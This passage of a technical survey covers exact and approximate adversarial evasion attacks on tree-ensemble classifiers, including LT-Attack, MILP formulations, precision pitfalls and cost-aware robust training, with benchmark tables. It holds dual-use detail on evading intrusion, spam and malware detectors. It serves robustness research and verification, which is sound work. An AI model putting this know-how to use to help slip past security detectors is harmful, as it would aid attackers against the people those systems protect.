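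For each of the remaining trees, the program intersects the boxes of all the other trees' leaves and walks down the tree, entering only branches that overlap this intersection. Every leaf it reaches gives a non-empty combination. Updating the score then takes one subtraction and one addition. On Zhang and colleagues' HIGGS model of 300 trees, about 14 trees constrained the point at a typical step, giving 24 possible moves in total, and the search took 107 steps on average. On MNIST, there were about 368 possible moves per step, and the search took 159 steps.

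When several trees share a threshold, an input that crosses it changes leaves in all of them, so LT-Attack allows this joint change as a single move. Under L1 and L∞, several moves often lead to the same distance, and the attack breaks these ties in favor of the smallest L2 distance.

With oblique splits, the argument about which trees to check still holds, but the shortcuts for boxes no longer work. Each possible move would require solving a linear or quadratic program to check that the region is non-empty and to find its nearest point.

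### Local optima and the convergence theorem

If the search in the example starts at (0.6, 0.9), trees 1 and 2 output +1 and tree 3 outputs −1. The nearest point to x in this region is (0.5, 0.5), at an L1 distance of 0.6. Flipping tree 1 or tree 2 makes the sum negative, and flipping tree 3 moves the point farther from x. The search therefore stops at 0.6, although the radius is 0.5, because it would have to flip trees 2 and 3 together to reach the closer point.

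Zhang and colleagues prove that the final answer is somewhat better than an ordinary local optimum. Their theorem covers the leaves in every combination that differs from the answer by one leaf and brings the point closer to x, whether or not that combination is adversarial. No valid combination of these leaves is both adversarial and closer to x than the answer, even if it differs from the answer in many trees.

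The proof supposes that a better combination exists and looks at the trees in which it differs from the answer. Changing only the tree that costs the least score keeps the decision changed. If that change costs nothing, the score is no worse than before. If it does cost something, so do all the others, and making one of them costs no more than making them all. This single change also brings the point closer, so the search would not have stopped. (The printed proof takes the minimum over all trees, which could select a tree that doesn't change. It should consider only the trees that differ.)

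The theorem does not cover leaves that help only when combined with another change. The +1 leaf of tree 3 in the example is such a leaf, because moving to it alone increases the distance. The guarantee therefore does not bound how far the answer is from the radius.

LT-Attack reduces the risk of a poor answer by searching from 20 starting points. To create each one, it adds random noise to x until the label changes, then uses a binary search to move straight back towards x for as long as the label stays changed. In the example, this would take the starting point (0.9, 0.9) to just beyond (0.5, 0.5), and the search would end at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Other directions lead to the better region. When a search stops, LT-Attack also tries up to 300 small random changes and continues if one produces a closer adversarial input.

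In *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, Pigmans (2024) examined attacks that run local searches from random starting points. Some starting points did much better than others, but better ways of choosing them were hard to find. Other random distributions improved results by up to 5–7% on parts of some datasets, but the gains disappeared on the rest of the data. Fixed directions sometimes helped on simple datasets and did much worse on large ones. Reusing points that had worked well for earlier inputs matched or slightly beat the random method, but only with a larger pool of such points. Every dataset also had inputs for which the attack always found the optimum.

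### How close LT-Attack comes to the exact radius

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP, mostly on the boosted models from Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiments. These are the average L∞ distances for models with ordinary training. Cube is Andriushchenko and Hein's random search, which moves a few features at a time to the edge of the allowed range.

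| Dataset | Exact radius (MILP) | LT-Attack | Cube | Approximate region-based | LT-Attack time | MILP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.247 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.002 s | 0.084 s |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.007 s | 6.60 s |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.038 s | 10 min |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.051 s | 27.5 s |
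| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.983 | 0.237 s | 375 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.607 | 0.370 s | 15 min |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.036 s | 52 min |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.963 | 0.222 s | 28.7 s |

LT-Attack had the best result of the approximate attacks on every dataset. Its average radius was within 15% of the exact one on five datasets, but about twice as large on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On HIGGS the two averages match, but they are reported to only one significant digit. Under L1, where the figures have two digits, LT-Attack's average on HIGGS was 23% above the optimum. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Covtype and HIGGS, the MILP averages cover only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for LT-Attack.

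The approximate region-based attack did badly on images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.983 means the attack typically changed at least one pixel by almost the full range. The region around a training image of another digit probably restricts hundreds of pixels, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any one of them. Yang and colleagues first reduced their images to 25 features, which avoids much of this problem. On HIGGS, the attack also took 55 seconds per input because it had to search 10.5 million training examples.

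The gaps were smaller for boosted models trained to resist attacks. On MNIST, LT-Attack found an average distance of 0.290, compared with an exact radius of 0.270. Because the gaps differ between models, LT-Attack understates the benefit of robust training. Its figures suggest a 10-fold increase in the average radius, whereas the exact figures show an increase of about 19-fold.

On random forests with ordinary training, the gaps nearly disappeared. Over 100 test inputs per dataset, LT-Attack's average L2 distance equalled the exact one to the reported precision on six of nine datasets, and was at most 7% larger on the others. Under L∞ it was at most 17% larger, a figure calculated from the rounded values 0.007 and 0.006. The MILP was also much faster on these forests, taking about 21 seconds per input on both MNIST and HIGGS. However, in the 2024 experiments described below, forests were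 usually slower to attack than boosted models, though their trees were up to 10 levels deep and the boosted trees at most 6.

In a test on MNIST, LT-Attack without its random changes reached an average L2 distance of 0.108. A variant that tried every leaf of every tree, rerunning the model each time, reduced the distance to 0.081 but took 23 times as long. Another variant, which moved one feature at a time, was slightly faster than LT-Attack, but the distance rose to 0.229.

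Zhang and colleagues also counted the trees in which LT-Attack's answer and the optimal one fell in different leaves. The median was 23 of 300 trees on HIGGS and 33 of 400 on MNIST. They estimated that a search allowed to change eight leaves at once could reach the optimum for about half of the HIGGS inputs, but listing all such moves would take far more time.

When the MILP is too slow, a defender can run LT-Attack together with a verifier to bound the radius from above and below. On the ordinary MNIST model under L∞, Chen and colleagues' verifier gave an average lower bound of 0.011 in about 9 seconds, so the average radius lies between 0.011 and 0.029. The interval is much wider for other norms. Under L1 it ran from 0.013 to 0.341, and the exact average was 0.207.

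Veritas can serve as an approximate attack too. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* reports that it was 25 to 60 times as fast as LT-Attack on four datasets, with the same success rate. But Veritas only had to find an adversarial input within a fixed distance, while LT-Attack is designed to minimise the distance. On boosted MNIST models with a limit of 0.3, Veritas's adversarial inputs were on average 0.289 from the originals, compared with 0.006 for the exact attack. Veritas's speed helps when checking a fixed distance, but these results don't show that it finds near-minimal changes faster.

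### Symbolic prediction and warm starts

Kantchelian and colleagues' own approximate attack (2016) uses a form of coordinate descent for the L0 norm, changing one feature at a time instead of one leaf. Each step makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the other decision, and the attack stops when the decision changes.

The simplest way to find that change is to try every feature in each of its intervals and run the whole model each time, which takes thousands of runs per step when there are thousands of thresholds. Symbolic prediction gets the same information by walking through each tree once. The walk follows the branch that the current input takes. It enters another branch only if the input could reach it by changing a single feature, and it records that feature and the interval its value must lie in.

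This gives a list of all leaves reachable by changing a single feature. For each feature, the program then sums the leaf scores over all trees to get the ensemble's score as a step function of that feature. In the three-tree example, the score at (0.2, 0.2) is −3. Raising x₁ increases it to −1 above 0.5 and to +1 above 0.7, while raising x₂ increases it only to −1. The attack therefore raises x₁ above 0.7 and succeeds in one step.

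Coordinate descent works poorly when two features have to change together. Suppose a tree outputs +1 only if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Starting from (0.2, 0.2), changing either feature alone leaves the score at −1, so the score provides no basis for choosing one change over another.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this attack to generate training data and to produce a starting solution, or warm start, for their MILP solver on the hardened model of 1,000 trees. LT-Attack's answer could also serve as a warm start for L1, L2 and L∞. A warm start lets the solver discard subproblems from the beginning, but it improves only the upper bound, and proving optimality also requires raising the lower bound.

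### Attacking many inputs to the same model

Evaluations usually attack hundreds or thousands of inputs to one model, and most methods solve each input from scratch. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* shows that these attacks tend to change the same features. Across 10,000 adversarial inputs that the MILP found for an MNIST model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of those inputs. The same was true for webspam.

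The paper's method learns which features these are and searches them first. It fixes all other features at their original values, removes the branches that the input can no longer reach, and runs the MILP or Veritas on the smaller ensemble. Any adversarial input it finds is also adversarial for the full ensemble, because the removed branches don't affect either prediction. If the search finds nothing, an adversarial input that changes other features may still exist, so the "mixed" version of the method then searches the full ensemble.

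To choose the features, the method attacks 100 inputs and ranks the features by how often the attacks changed them. It then tests the top 5% on another 100 inputs, and enlarges the set to 10%, 20% and 30% if necessary. It accepts a set once the test shows, with 90% confidence, that the reduced search misses fewer than a quarter of the inputs for which an attack exists. If every test fails, it uses the top 40%.

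Across ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the reduced search was 9 times as fast as the full one on average, and the mixed version was 4 times as fast. The reduced search missed 7.5% of the attacks on average and 17.1% at worst. The gains were inconsistent on datasets with fewer than 25 features. The experiments covered only the L∞ norm.

The mixed version finds an adversarial input within the chosen distance whenever the full search can, so it gives the right accuracy at that distance. It does not find the nearest adversarial input, because it accepts the reduced search's answer without checking the other features. These are the results for 10,000 MILP attacks on boosted models of 50 trees:

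| Dataset | Full search | Mixed search | Average distance, full | Average distance, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 9.9 min | 4.7 min | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 h | 22.9 min | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| HIGGS | 3.3 h | 1.8 h | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| MNIST | 23.9 min | 4.7 min | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Webspam | 24.2 min | 6.6 min | 0.002 | 0.006 |

On MNIST and webspam, the mixed search overestimated the average radius by a factor of about three, even though it used an exact solver. Someone who needs radii could still use its answers to warm-start the full search.

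### How a weak attack makes boosted trees look robust

In the phishing experiment described at the start, an XGBoost model appeared almost perfectly robust under the gradient-estimating attack ZOO and quite fragile under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev found the same pattern on three datasets of network traffic. They also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only predicted labels. The figures are accuracies averaged over perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

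| Dataset | XGBoost: ZOO | XGBoost: HopSkipJump | XGBoost: Square | Forest: ZOO | Forest: HopSkipJump | Forest: Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

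The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost persisted when Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the experiment with five random seeds. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

The weak attack also changed which model looked better. Under ZOO, XGBoost appeared more robust than the random forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, the forest was more robust on three of them, by a wide margin on phishing and narrowly on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021. ZOO was less misleading on forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to smoother decision boundaries. But a forest's score, like XGBoost's, is constant within each region, so the more likely reason is that the forest's score changes in more and smaller steps. The forests' trees were deeper than XGBoost's on every dataset, so a small change to a feature is more likely to cross a threshold.

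An attack can avoid estimating gradients of the loss and still be unreliable. On UNSW-NB15, HopSkipJump left the forest with an average accuracy of 0.844, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.184. HopSkipJump ran on fewer inputs, 120 instead of 300, but that can't explain such a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with exact answers in 2020, its average L∞ distance on their ordinary MNIST model was about 8 times the exact radius. The ratio was about 2 for LT-Attack, which reads the thresholds directly from the model.

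## Making the result valid for real inputs and real software

An attack may return feature values that describe something impossible, such as a loan applicant with 2.2 children. Even if the values are possible, the deployed program rounds its numbers and may give them a different label from the one the attack calculated. Ignoring the limits of real data makes a model look less robust than it is, while ignoring rounding can make it look either more or less robust.

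### Adding the limits of real data

Suppose both features in the ensemble of trees A, B and C are counts, so they must be whole numbers. The L∞ attack on (2, 1) ended just beyond (2.2, 1.8). Rounding that point gives (2, 2), where the trees' scores are −2, +1.5 and −1. The sum is −1.5, so the decision has not changed. Rounding the answer afterwards is therefore unreliable, and the search itself has to respect the limit. These are the nearest whole-number points in the five positive regions:

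| Combination | Nearest whole-number point | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1C1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A1B2C1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2.236 | 3 |
| A1B2C2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| A3B2C1 | (0, 5) | 4 | 4.472 | 6 |
| A3B2C2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |

Limiting the inputs raises the robustness radius from 0.8 to 1 in L∞, from 0.825 to 1.414 in L2, and from 1.0 to 2 in L1. A limit can only remove candidate adversarial inputs, so it never lowers the radius. A radius computed without the limits is still a valid lower bound, but its adversarial input may be useless because it violates them.

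Other limits also become constraints on the new input z. Several of these come from a list by Parmentier and Vidal, whose own experiments held sex fixed and let age only rise:

| Limit | Constraint | Does a box stay a box? |
|---|---|---|
| Value range | 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 | yes |
| Whole numbers | zⱼ is a whole number | yes, after rounding its ends inwards |
| Feature that cannot change | zⱼ = xⱼ | yes |
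| Feature that can only rise | zⱼ ≥ xⱼ | yes |
| One-hot category | columns are 0 or 1 and add up to 1 | no |
| "If feature 1 is true, so is feature 2" | z₂ ≥ z₁ | no |
| Linear link between features | for example, z₁ ≤ z₂ | no |

The first four limits only trim each box, so the closed formula and the search for overlapping boxes still work. Oblique regions need a solver anyway, and whole-number features turn the program for each region into an integer program. In the example without whole numbers, preventing x₁ from increasing raises the radius to 0.9 in L∞ and to 1 in both L2 and L1.

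A one-hot encoding represents a category by one 0-or-1 column for each possible value. Without a constraint, an attack could return an applicant who is both employed and retired, or neither. In the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues, let pᵢ be 1 if column i is below 0.5. For K columns, the constraint is

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1,

which leaves exactly one column at 1. Changing the category alters two columns, so it counts as 2 in L0 and L1. Giving each column half the usual weight corrects this.

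The rule that checking pairs of leaves is enough also fails for categorical features. Suppose an item must be red, green or blue, and three leaves require "not red", "not green" and "not blue". Any two of these leaves share a colour, but no colour satisfies all three.

Links between numerical features also affect the distance. For example, a network flow's average packet can't be longer than its longest packet. Kantchelian and colleagues' objective uses the nearest end of each feature's interval separately, and those ends may violate the link. The program then needs a variable for each linked feature's value, as it does for oblique splits. Some links are nonlinear. A flow's total bytes equal its number of packets times their average size, which gives a linear constraint only if one of those two factors is fixed.

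An exact attack has to include "missing" as an extra option for each feature that the attacker can leave blank. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program learns during training which branch a missing value should take at each test. A missing value can therefore pass one test and fail another in a combination that no number could produce.

### Unequal costs

A norm counts a change of 0.1 the same in every feature and in both directions, but an exact attack can weight changes differently. Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate weight for each feature in L0, and Parmentier and Vidal allow separate weights for increases and decreases in L0, L1 and L2. For an axis-parallel ensemble, the weights only change the table of interval distances. For an oblique region, the program splits each change into an increase uⱼ and a decrease vⱼ, both at least 0, so that zⱼ = xⱼ + uⱼ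 − vⱼ. It then minimises the weighted sum of the increases and decreases, which is still a linear program.

The attack may choose a different region when some feature changes cost more than others. In the whole-number example, suppose raising either feature costs 3 per unit and lowering it costs 1. Moving to (1, 2) or (3, 2), the nearest points in both L∞ and L2, costs 4 or 6 respectively. Lowering x₁ to 0 costs only 2, so the lowest-cost attack moves to (0, 1).

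### From feature values back to a network flow or a file

Kantchelian and colleagues worked directly on feature values and left out the step that extracts features from a real object. This omission makes little difference for their digit images, because each pixel is a feature that can vary independently. But an attacker who wants to disguise a program or a network flow has to edit the object itself, and the detector then computes the features from the edited version.

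The attack may return feature values that no working object has, in which case the computed radius is smaller than the change a real attack needs. One easy edit can also change many features by a lot. For example, adding an unused library to a program takes little work, but it may change both the program's size and its list of imports, which moves it far in feature space. The radius is then still a lower bound on the change in features, but it doesn't measure the attacker's effort.

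Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani note in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that attackers usually change a network flow's duration or its number of bytes or packets, and only by amounts that leave the underlying attack working. A system designer can set separate limits for each of these features in the verifier VoTE. This makes the result more realistic, but separate limits still allow combinations of values that no flow could have. To show that an evasion is real, someone has to build the flow or file, extract its features again, and check that it evades the detector and that the attack still works.

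Researchers sometimes also require the new input to look typical. Parmentier and Vidal do this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual inputs reach a leaf after few splits. They require a minimum average depth, which fits into the same mixed-integer program because the isolation forest is also a tree ensemble. On credit-card data, none of their 20 unconstrained results met this requirement, and imposing it raised the average distance from the original input from 0.03 to 0.56. The requirement is sensible when the result is used to advise a person seeking a loan. For an attacker, it is relevant only if the system rejects unusual inputs. Otherwise, imposing it would overstate the model's robustness.

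### Training and attacking with realistic costs

The main objection to norm distances in security is that they don't reflect how hard each change is for an attacker to make. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one that developed the 2019 verifier) gives the example of malware, where removing a digital signature is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft. In the paper's small example with four data points, a split chosen to resist equal changes in both features is 75% accurate against such changes, but only 50% accurate against an attack that reflects how hard each feature realistically is to change. A split chosen with that difficulty in mind classifies all four points correctly, with or without the attack.

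One approach keeps the exact attack but changes the costs. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, based on how much money the change costs, whether it disables the attack, and whether it looks suspicious. Each rating sets how far the feature may change in that direction, so the box around each training point extends further in the lower-cost directions.

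For each threshold it considers, the training method finds the training points that could cross the threshold within their boxes and assigns each in turn to whichever side makes the split worse. It then picks the threshold that scores best after these assignments. The assignment is a heuristic because n such points have 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many to try.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues first tested the training method with equal costs on four standard datasets. The average L∞ distance of the MILP attack was 2.78 times as large as for ordinary boosted trees and 1.25 times as large as for an earlier robust training method. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7. One of these forests was robust partly because it rarely predicted the less common class. Its accuracy was 92% on test data in which 90% of the examples belonged to the more common class.

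They then applied the full method to spam links on Twitter, using 25 features and about 423,000 labelled examples. Spammers can remove hashtags at negligible cost, for instance, but reducing the geographical distance between the servers in a chain of redirections is expensive. To measure robustness, they used the MILP attack to minimise a weighted sum of the changes. Under the first set of weights, one unit of change costs 1, 2 or 4 for the three cheaper ratings, and changes with a high rating are forbidden. The second set uses 1, 2, 3 and 3, so it allows every change. These are the results for boosted trees, including two of their 19 cost-aware models:

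| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average attack cost, first weights | Average attack cost, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Earlier method, L∞ range 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Earlier method, L∞ range 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Earlier method, L∞ range 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost-aware, model M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
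| Cost-aware, model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

The paper's main result is that the attack cost was 10.6 times as high for M2 as for the ordinary model. However, M2 had 150 trees of depth up to 24, while the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8, so the training method may not account for all of the increase. M2's attack cost of 0.106 is still low in absolute terms, equivalent to changing one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

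M6 had higher accuracy, fewer false positives and higher attack costs than the L∞ model trained with range 0.03. The other two L∞ models had even higher attack costs than M6, but far more false positives. Modelling the costs therefore gave a better trade-off between robustness and false positives, though not the highest robustness. Permitting larger changes during training didn't reliably increase robustness. In the family of models that includes M2, the attack cost under the first weights rose from 0.099 to 0.106 and then fell to 0.034 as the permitted changes grew.

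A cost model answers the objection only to the extent that the expert's ratings are accurate. The spam attack also changes each feature independently, although many features describe the same chain of redirections. For example, a chain can't contain more top-level domains (endings such as .com) than domains. Yizheng Chen and colleagues suggest using separate budgets for different kinds of cost to respect the constraints on real objects, but leave this to future work.

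### Strict boundaries and guard values

In the original example with continuous features, the nearest point (2.2, 1.8) lies on a boundary that belongs to other leaves. This point falls in A2, B1 and C2, where the sum is −4.5, so an attack can approach the radius of 0.8 but not attain it. Adding a guard value of 0.0001 to both features gives (2.2001, 1.8001), where the sum is +1.5 and the distance is 0.8001.

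The leaf region that includes the boundary depends on the software. In scikit-learn, a value equal to the threshold goes left with the smaller values, whereas in XGBoost it goes right with the larger ones. Khouna and colleagues therefore had to use a different convention for each library in their comparison. An attack that uses the wrong convention will put its guard value on the wrong side of the threshold.

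A guard value can also hide a region that is narrower than itself. Suppose three trees test x₁ at the thresholds 0.5, 0.50005 and 0.9:

| Value of x₁ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.50005 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| above 0.50005, up to 0.9 | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| above 0.9 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +1 |

For an input at x₁ = 0.2, the true radius is 0.3. A linear program with a guard value of 0.0001 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5001 and x₁ ≤ 0.50005 in the narrow region, so it wrongly treats the region as empty. The attack then moves to x₁ = 0.9001 and reports a radius of about 0.7 as exact.

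The MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues uses the guard value only in its objective. It would find the narrow region and report a distance of 0.3001, which is nearly right, but the input x₁ = 0.5001 lies outside the region, and the model gives it the original label. Parmentier and Vidal's constraints avoid both errors by making the margin a fixed fraction of the interval's width. For a box, a program can also return a point between the threshold and the far end of the interval, and report the distance to the threshold as the limit.

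### Single-precision inputs and thresholds

A single-precision (32-bit) number has about seven significant digits, and a double-precision (64-bit) number has about 16. XGBoost converts its inputs to 32 bits, so an attack that compares inputs with the same thresholds in 64 bits can assign an input to the wrong leaf.

Stevenson's *XGBoost from JSON* gives an example with dates written as whole numbers. The model tests whether the date is below 20180132. In 64-bit arithmetic, 20180131 passes. But XGBoost uses 32-bit floats, which are 2 apart at this size, so it rounds the date up to 20180132, which fails the test.

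Another problem in the same example is that the exported file leaves out the model's intercept, a constant that XGBoost adds to every score. The leaf score for the earliest dates is +0.514 in the file, but XGBoost's own score for them is −0.179, and the difference of 0.693 matches the intercept. An attack that used only the exported leaves would start with the wrong label. Stevenson writes that the manual calculation equals XGBoost's, but every printed comparison is false, presumably because the export and the text no longer match.

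Small differences of this kind also occur in ordinary decimals. tidymodels' *float precision*, a page about translating tree models into database queries, gives an example in which a model stores the training value 6.226 as the threshold 6.2259998. In 64 bits, an input of 6.226 is above the threshold, but the original model rounds the input too and treats the two as equal. The page says that data rarely fall exactly on a boundary, but exact attacks nearly always produce inputs on a boundary or just beyond it.

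Rounding can erase a guard value too. Adding 0.0001 to a 32-bit threshold of 2,048 or more and rounding the result gives the same threshold again. A safer choice for an axis-parallel split is the next 32-bit number beyond the threshold. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani count 1,065,353,217 such numbers between 0 and 1. Because this count is finite, a smallest successful change exists in the deployed program, even though none exists over the real numbers. For an oblique split, the margin must also exceed the rounding error of the weighted sum.

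The right precision depends on the library, and sources disagree about LightGBM. The tidymodels page lists it among the programs that convert data to 32 bits during training. Karatay and Newman (2026) treat LightGBM models as 64-bit in *TreeWalker*, a paper on faster predictions for groups of similar inputs. Their results matched a 64-bit reference program exactly on all 30.2 million rows when they added the tree outputs in the same order. The simplest way to find out what an installed version does is to test a few inputs on either side of a threshold.

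### Sums, ties and solver tolerances

Rounding also affects the total score, and the size of the error depends on the order in which the program adds the trees' outputs. Karatay and Newman compared XGBoost's 32-bit sums with exactly rounded ones for 117,096 inputs to 292 models. Every sum differed, by up to 0.0000395. Such an error matters only when the score is very close to the decision threshold, but an exact attack accepts any region on the other side of the threshold, however close its score is to it. Near the threshold, a more accurate sum can be worse at predicting the label XGBoost will give.

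Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore built VoTE to use the same precision and order of operations as the libraries it supports. For a random forest, it adds up all the trees' scores and then divides by the number of trees, as scikit-learn does. Another library might divide each tree's score before adding, which can change the rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that the output bounds a verifier computes for a neural network under one order of operations may not hold for software that uses another.

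The extreme case is a tie, where the exact sum of the tree scores equals the decision threshold. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 from three trees sum to exactly 0. Adding them in that order in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a model that requires a score above 0 predicts positive, while a method that calculates with exact fractions would predict negative.

Optimisation solvers add their own errors, because they accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance. If the tolerance is larger than the margin on the score, the solver may return an input that doesn't change the model's decision. Khouna and colleagues tightened Gurobi's tolerances to 10⁻⁹ and reduced the margin from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷. The new margin is well above the tolerance but far below the largest rounding error that Karatay and Newman found in XGBoost. Karatay and Newman's models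 had up to 2,000 trees, so errors were probably smaller in the 100-tree models of Khouna and colleagues.

A large margin can exclude genuine adversarial inputs with low scores, but two runs can bound the radius from above and below. Let δ be an upper limit on the rounding error of the score, and suppose the original decision is negative. The first run accepts only leaf combinations with a sum above δ, which are certain to change the decision. The second accepts every combination with a sum of at least −δ, so it includes all those that might change the decision. If rounding in the split tests is also accounted for, the radius of the deployed model lies between the two distances. These distances will usually be equal, in which case rounding in the sum doesn't affect the result.

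Converting a model to other software can introduce errors much larger than those from rounding. Karatay and Newman found that tl2cgen, which compiles tree ensembles into C code, wrongly treats certain ordinary 64-bit values as missing. This defect changed the output for 2,579 of their test rows, by up to 0.88, so a robustness result for the original model would not have covered the compiled version.

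### Checking the answer

The following checks catch most of these problems:

1. **Compare predictions before attacking.** Run the test set through both the deployed model and the attack's copy of the trees, and add some inputs exactly on the thresholds. A constant difference in scores suggests a missing intercept.
2. **Run the returned input through the deployed model.** Use the same file format and number type as in normal operation. Check that the label has changed and that the input respects every limit on the data.
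3. **Compare two independent methods.** On a small ensemble, enumerating the leaf combinations should give the same radius as a general solver. On a large one, run an approximate attack as well. If it finds a valid adversarial input closer than the supposedly exact radius, the exact result is wrong.
4. **Confirm that the bounds meet.** The solver's lower and upper bounds on the distance should agree to within the stated precision. If they don't, report both.
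5. **Report timeouts separately.** An unfinished search is neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness.

The second check confirms only the upper bound, while the third and fourth test the lower bound. The fourth check can't replace the third, because a solver's bounds can meet at the wrong value if its description of the model is wrong, as in the example with the hidden region.

Solver timeouts can noticeably change the measured robustness. Suppose a model classifies 100 test inputs correctly, and the solver proves 70 of them robust at some distance, finds attacks on 18, and leaves 12 undecided. The share of robust inputs is then between 70% and 82%. Dropping the undecided inputs would give about 80%, but this assumes they are like the others, and inputs on which a solver times out may well be different.

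## Judging models and defences by exact distances

An exact radius describes one model at one input. To compare models or test whether a defence works, researchers compute the radius at many test inputs and summarise the results. The summary can mislead even if every radius is correct.

### Summarising many radii

The most common summary is the average radius, which a few large values can dominate. Suppose model A has a radius of 0.1 at each of ten test inputs, while model B has a radius of 0.02 at nine of them and 0.82 at the tenth. Both average 0.1, but an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 succeeds on nine of the inputs against B and on none against A.

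Robust accuracy at a distance ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least ε. Yang and colleagues call the corresponding probability over the data distribution "astuteness". At ε = 0.05, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 10%. At ε = 0.2, A's drops to 0% and B's stays at 10%, so which model looks better can depend on ε.

A plot of robust accuracy against ε shows the whole distribution of distances. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. The area under it equals the accuracy multiplied by the average radius of the correctly classified inputs. Most studies report only that average radius, which a defence can raise without making any input safer if it makes the model misclassify the inputs nearest to its boundary. The area is a useful check because it also accounts for the lost accuracy.

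Exact solving removes uncertainty about each input's radius, but robust accuracy is still subject to sampling error. With 100 test inputs, a robust accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

### Tree ensembles against other models in 2016

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained on 11,876 MNIST images and chose each model's settings to minimise its error on the 1,990 test images, because they wanted the best version of every model. They then attacked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly.

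| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression with L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression with L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | upper bounds |
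| Support vector machine with Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | upper bounds |

The two tree ensembles were the least robust models in all four norms. The paper gives these results only as box plots, but *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) later reported figures for a boosted model trained with the same number of trees and depth. Over 100 images, its average exact radius was 0.064 in L∞, 0.182 in L2 and 0.721 in L1. The L1 figure means that, on average, the changes to all 784 pixels added up to less than turning one pixel from black to white.

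The comparison is slightly unfair to the trees, because the attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine were heuristic and may have missed closer adversarial images. The other three models do not have this problem. The groups of linear classifiers were as accurate as the forest and had larger exact distances.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted model with a method called adversarial boosting. Before training each new tree, they attacked every training image, changing up to 28 pixels to push the current model's score as far as possible towards the wrong answer. They added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the model on more than 11 million altered images. The resulting model, which used trees of depth 6 instead of 4, had a test error of 0.20%.

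The hardened model had larger L0 distances than any of the others, but smaller L1, L2 and L∞ distances than the ordinary boosted model. These distances are only upper bounds, because the solver did not finish. The true distances may be smaller, so the L0 gain is unproved, but the losses in the other norms are real because smaller distances would only increase them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the training had such a limited effect because the final model keeps the trees from the first rounds. These trees were built without the adversarial images that later rounds produce, and they may be the model's weak point.

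### Three defences on single trees

A single tree allows a cleaner test of defences because the exact region-based attack is fast on a single tree. Yang and colleagues compared three defences on nine datasets, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

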